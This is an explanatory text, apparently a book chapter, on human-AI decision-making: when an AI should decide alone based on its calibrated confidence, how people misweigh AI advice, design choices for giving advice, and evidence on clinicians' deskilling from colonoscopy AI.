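Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true. If the AI decides alone, it chooses the more likely answer and is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see the AI's estimate *x*. The AI should decide alone whenever *V*(*x*) is lower than the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*.

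A rational person would never be less accurate than the AI, because copying the AI is enough to match it. The participants often were less accurate. Overall, they did better than the AI when its estimate was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, they were right 62% of the time, and when it gave 57%, they were right about 64% of the time. But at 81% they were right only about 79% of the time, and at 24% they were right about 73% of the time, when copying the AI would have given 76%.

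Agarwal and colleagues assumed that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the AI arrived at it. For example, people should do equally well with a group of statements all rated at 70% and with a mixture of statements rated at 50% and 90%, if the AI describes each as 70% likely. This assumption let them predict how well people would do under arrangements they had not yet tried. In September 2024, they tested five arrangements with new participants, who judged 40 statements each:

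| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| People, with only three levels of AI estimate | 72.5% |
| The AI when confident; people otherwise, with its estimates | 74.9% |
| The AI when confident; people otherwise, without its estimates | 74.7% |
| The AI alone (calculated) | 73.3% |

People were more accurate with the AI's estimates than without them, but still less accurate than the AI alone, as is usual in such experiments. Letting the AI decide the cases on which it was confident raised accuracy to 74.9%, clearly higher than either people or the AI achieved alone. The gain over the AI was 1.6 percentage points, so people's contribution was small.

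Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest made almost no difference. The AI was unsure about those statements, so its estimates contained little information. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated that a statistical model combining the AI's estimates with the participants' own in the best way would be 75.3% accurate on this task, hardly better than simply dividing the cases between people and the AI.

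All five predictions from the first stage were within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people without the AI's estimates, who did better than predicted. This is probably because statements on which the AI was confident were also somewhat easier for people, which the assumption about *V*(*x*) does not allow for. A designer could use the same method for different people and tasks but would need to measure *V*(*x*) again.

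Dividing the cases also saved a lot of work. When people decided every case with the AI's estimates, they spent an average of 45 seconds on each statement. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, the average fell to 20 seconds, counting those cases as zero. Without the estimates, the average was 16 seconds, because the AI also decided a slightly wider range of cases. Withholding the estimates therefore saved four seconds per statement, and the accompanying difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

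### Why people fell short of the AI

People worked less when the AI was confident. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%. In the second stage, participants said they used an outside source for 69% of statements when they saw no AI estimates and for 63% when they did. But the reduced effort made their own evidence only slightly worse, mainly on statements that the AI rated as very likely false.

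Most of the loss came from the way people weighed the evidence. Someone who follows the AI too rarely may trust their own evidence too much or the AI's too little, and both mistakes can produce the same *V*(*x*). Agarwal and colleagues separated them by comparing how people judged statements with and without the AI's estimates. One version of their analysis uses the formula

combined odds = (own odds)^*c* × (AI's odds)^*b*.

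If the two sources of evidence are independent and the starting odds are even, a rational person gives their own evidence a weight of *c* = 1 and the AI's a weight of *b* = 1, which is the rule for multiplying odds from the section on combining answers. The participants had *c* = 1.6 and *b* = 0.8, so they gave their own evidence far too much weight and the AI's slightly too little. An earlier study of professional radiologists found *c* = 0.87 and *b* = 0.26, which means they weighed their own evidence about right but largely neglected the AI's.

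Both mistakes can lead to the same wrong decision. Suppose a person's own evidence makes a claim 70% likely and the AI's makes it 20% likely. The combined probability should be 37%, but it is 56% with the participants' weights and 59% with the radiologists' weights, so both groups would accept a claim they should reject.

The remedy depends on which mistake people make. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting the participants' overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Telling them that the AI was better than they thought would have helped them very little, although it might help the radiologists. Perhaps professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs trust the advice but misjudge their own abilities. The studies also differed in task and method, so this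 is only a guess.

### What a stronger AI leaves for people to decide

In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with a much stronger model. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, with web search, assess 5,000 of the statements, then calibrated its estimates and combined them with *V*(*x*) from the first stage.

By itself, GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 86.4% of the statements. If people decided every case using its estimates, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division would give people 13.9% of the cases and reach 86.7%, about 0.3 percentage points above the AI alone. For GPT-4o, the best division would give people 45.5% of the cases and raise accuracy by 2.3 points. GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain about far fewer statements, and most of those left to people are near the edges of the range from 0.33 to 0.69, where people are barely better than the AI.

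The projection reuses the human data from 2024, so it assumes that people would do as well on a statement that GPT-5.6 Sol rates at 50% as they did on one that GPT-4o rated at 50%. This may be too optimistic. In 2024, people had evidence the AI lacked because only they could search the web. A statement that remains uncertain after a strong model has searched the web is probably hard for a person with a search engine too. But people today might have better tools than the participants had.

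Faulty labels also affect the figures. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer. The official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them, and the model was wrong in the other eight. If that share held for all its recorded errors, the model's real error rate would be about 5% instead of 13.6%, although a sample of 20 is compatible with anything from about 3% to 9%. When the official answer is at fault, a person who "corrects" the AI may only be matching that mistake, so people's real contribution is even harder to estimate than the projection suggests.

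### Working rules for giving advice

Many organisations require a person to make every decision, so they cannot divide the cases this way. They can still choose when and how the AI gives its advice.

A common rule is that people answer before seeing the advice. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) mentions an X-ray tool, used by hundreds of institutions, that gives its diagnosis only after the physician has made an initial reading. The rule gives an organisation a record of people's own opinions, but it did not clearly improve the final decision in either of the two experiments in the previous section that varied the order.

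Designers can also make people pause, for example by delaying the AI's answer or asking for a reason before they accept it. Psychologists call such methods cognitive forcing. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori suggest, as an idea to test, that cognitive forcing might restore critical thinking among doctors who use AI. They were replying to *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues. Like checks, pauses make most sense in cases where errors are more likely.

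An AI can prompt people to think by pointing out an important decision without recommending an answer. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries. At critical moments, the AI showed players the best move in some games and said only that the moment was critical in others. Both kinds of help improved play, and seeing the best move helped more at that moment. But after being shown a move, players made more mistakes and took longer over their next moves, while players who had received only a warning went on to play better. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a recommended move from the warning alone. Weaker players got less, since knowing that a position is critical is not much use to a player who can't find the right move.

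The advice can also be quite coarse. In one version of the fact-checking experiment, people saw only whether a statement belonged to a group whose statements were 24%, 57% or 81% likely to be true. They were right 72.5% of the time, practically the same as with exact estimates. Three levels may therefore be enough if each corresponds to a known frequency. A label such as "likely true" is much less informative if the designer hasn't measured how often the answers given that label are true.

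Advice can do harm even when the AI is more accurate overall, so it may be better to withhold some of it. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that advice can improve a decision only when it contradicts the person, and that people take time to resolve each disagreement. They propose a system that learns how accurate a particular person is, how confident they are, and how they respond to advice. It withholds advice that it predicts will do more harm than good. A less accurate AI may be a better advisor than a more accurate one if it is accurate on the cases the person tends to get wrong.

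In the yes-or-no example from the previous section, the user felt sure of their own answer in 100 of the 260 disagreements. They still switched to the AI's answer in 40 of those, which lost a net 8 right answers. If the AI gave no advice when the user felt sure, the user would get 860 questions right instead of 852 and have 100 fewer disagreements to resolve. Always following the AI would get 900 right, so selective advice is mainly useful when a person has to decide.

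In simulations based on earlier findings about human behaviour, Wolczynski and colleagues found that their system added more value than ordinary AI advisors and avoided making people's decisions worse. Real users might react differently, for instance by taking the AI's silence as agreement and becoming too confident.

### Reasons to keep a person in charge

The best division in the fact-checking study is best only in its accuracy on a fixed set of cases. An organisation may have other reasons to want a person to decide. Having people decide every case lowered accuracy by 2.6 points in the experiment, from 74.9% to 72.3%, and would lower it by 3.7 points in the projection for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other benefits would have to justify both the loss of accuracy and the additional work.

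One of these reasons is accountability, because a patient or defendant may want a person who can explain the decision and answer for it. But responsibility can discourage independent judgement. Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), notes that an expert who wrongly overrules the AI will have to defend that decision, so agreeing may seem less risky. A person who approves every answer for this reason adds no protection against errors, even though they can be held responsible for them.

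People can also notice problems that past accuracy does not reveal. Tucker warns that a biased AI could repeat a mistake on a massive scale if nobody supervises it. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted on the same page, points out that an AI system can become unavailable, for example after a cyberattack. People then need to know how to do the work themselves.

Scientific American reported in 2026 that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in an American survey feared losing their skills by relying too much on AI. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) distinguishes losing a skill (deskilling) from never acquiring it and from learning it wrongly by picking up the AI's mistakes. Dividing cases by the AI's confidence could make skills harder to acquire, because trainees may have to start with the difficult cases if the AI takes all the easy ones.

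The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors measure its quality partly by how often they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. In 1,443 such examinations by 19 experienced doctors, the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

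Critics offered other explanations. Venet Osmani, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. The study was not randomised, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. Budzyń and colleagues describe the work as a source of hypotheses to test, not as definitive proof.

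In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among the less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it was removed. Among the experienced doctors, it was 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before.

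This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish study. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the examinations without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Their result for experienced doctors is also imprecise, with a confidence interval that includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether AI reduces doctors' unaided skill and, if so, for how long.

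van de Sande and colleagues argue that some loss of skill may be harmless if doctors put their attention to better use, such as examining more of the bowel's surface. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI switched off.

In the running example, outages alone would hardly justify such practice. Suppose the user answers 5% of the questions without AI, which costs 40 per question instead of the 7 it costs to check the AI's answer. This adds 1.65 to the average cost per question. If the AI is unavailable for 1% of questions and practice keeps the user's error rate at 20% instead of 30%, the average saving is only 0.1 per question.

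But users need their skill to check the AI's answers. If lack of practice reduced the share of errors they catch from 80% to 60%, the average cost of checking would rise from 7 to 9. If practising on 5% of questions, at a cost of 40 each, kept the share at 80%, the average over all questions would be 0.95 × 7 + 0.05 × 40 = 8.65, so the practice would be just worthwhile. The colonoscopy studies did not test how much practice it takes to preserve a skill, so an organisation would have to find out by tracking how many errors its staff catch.
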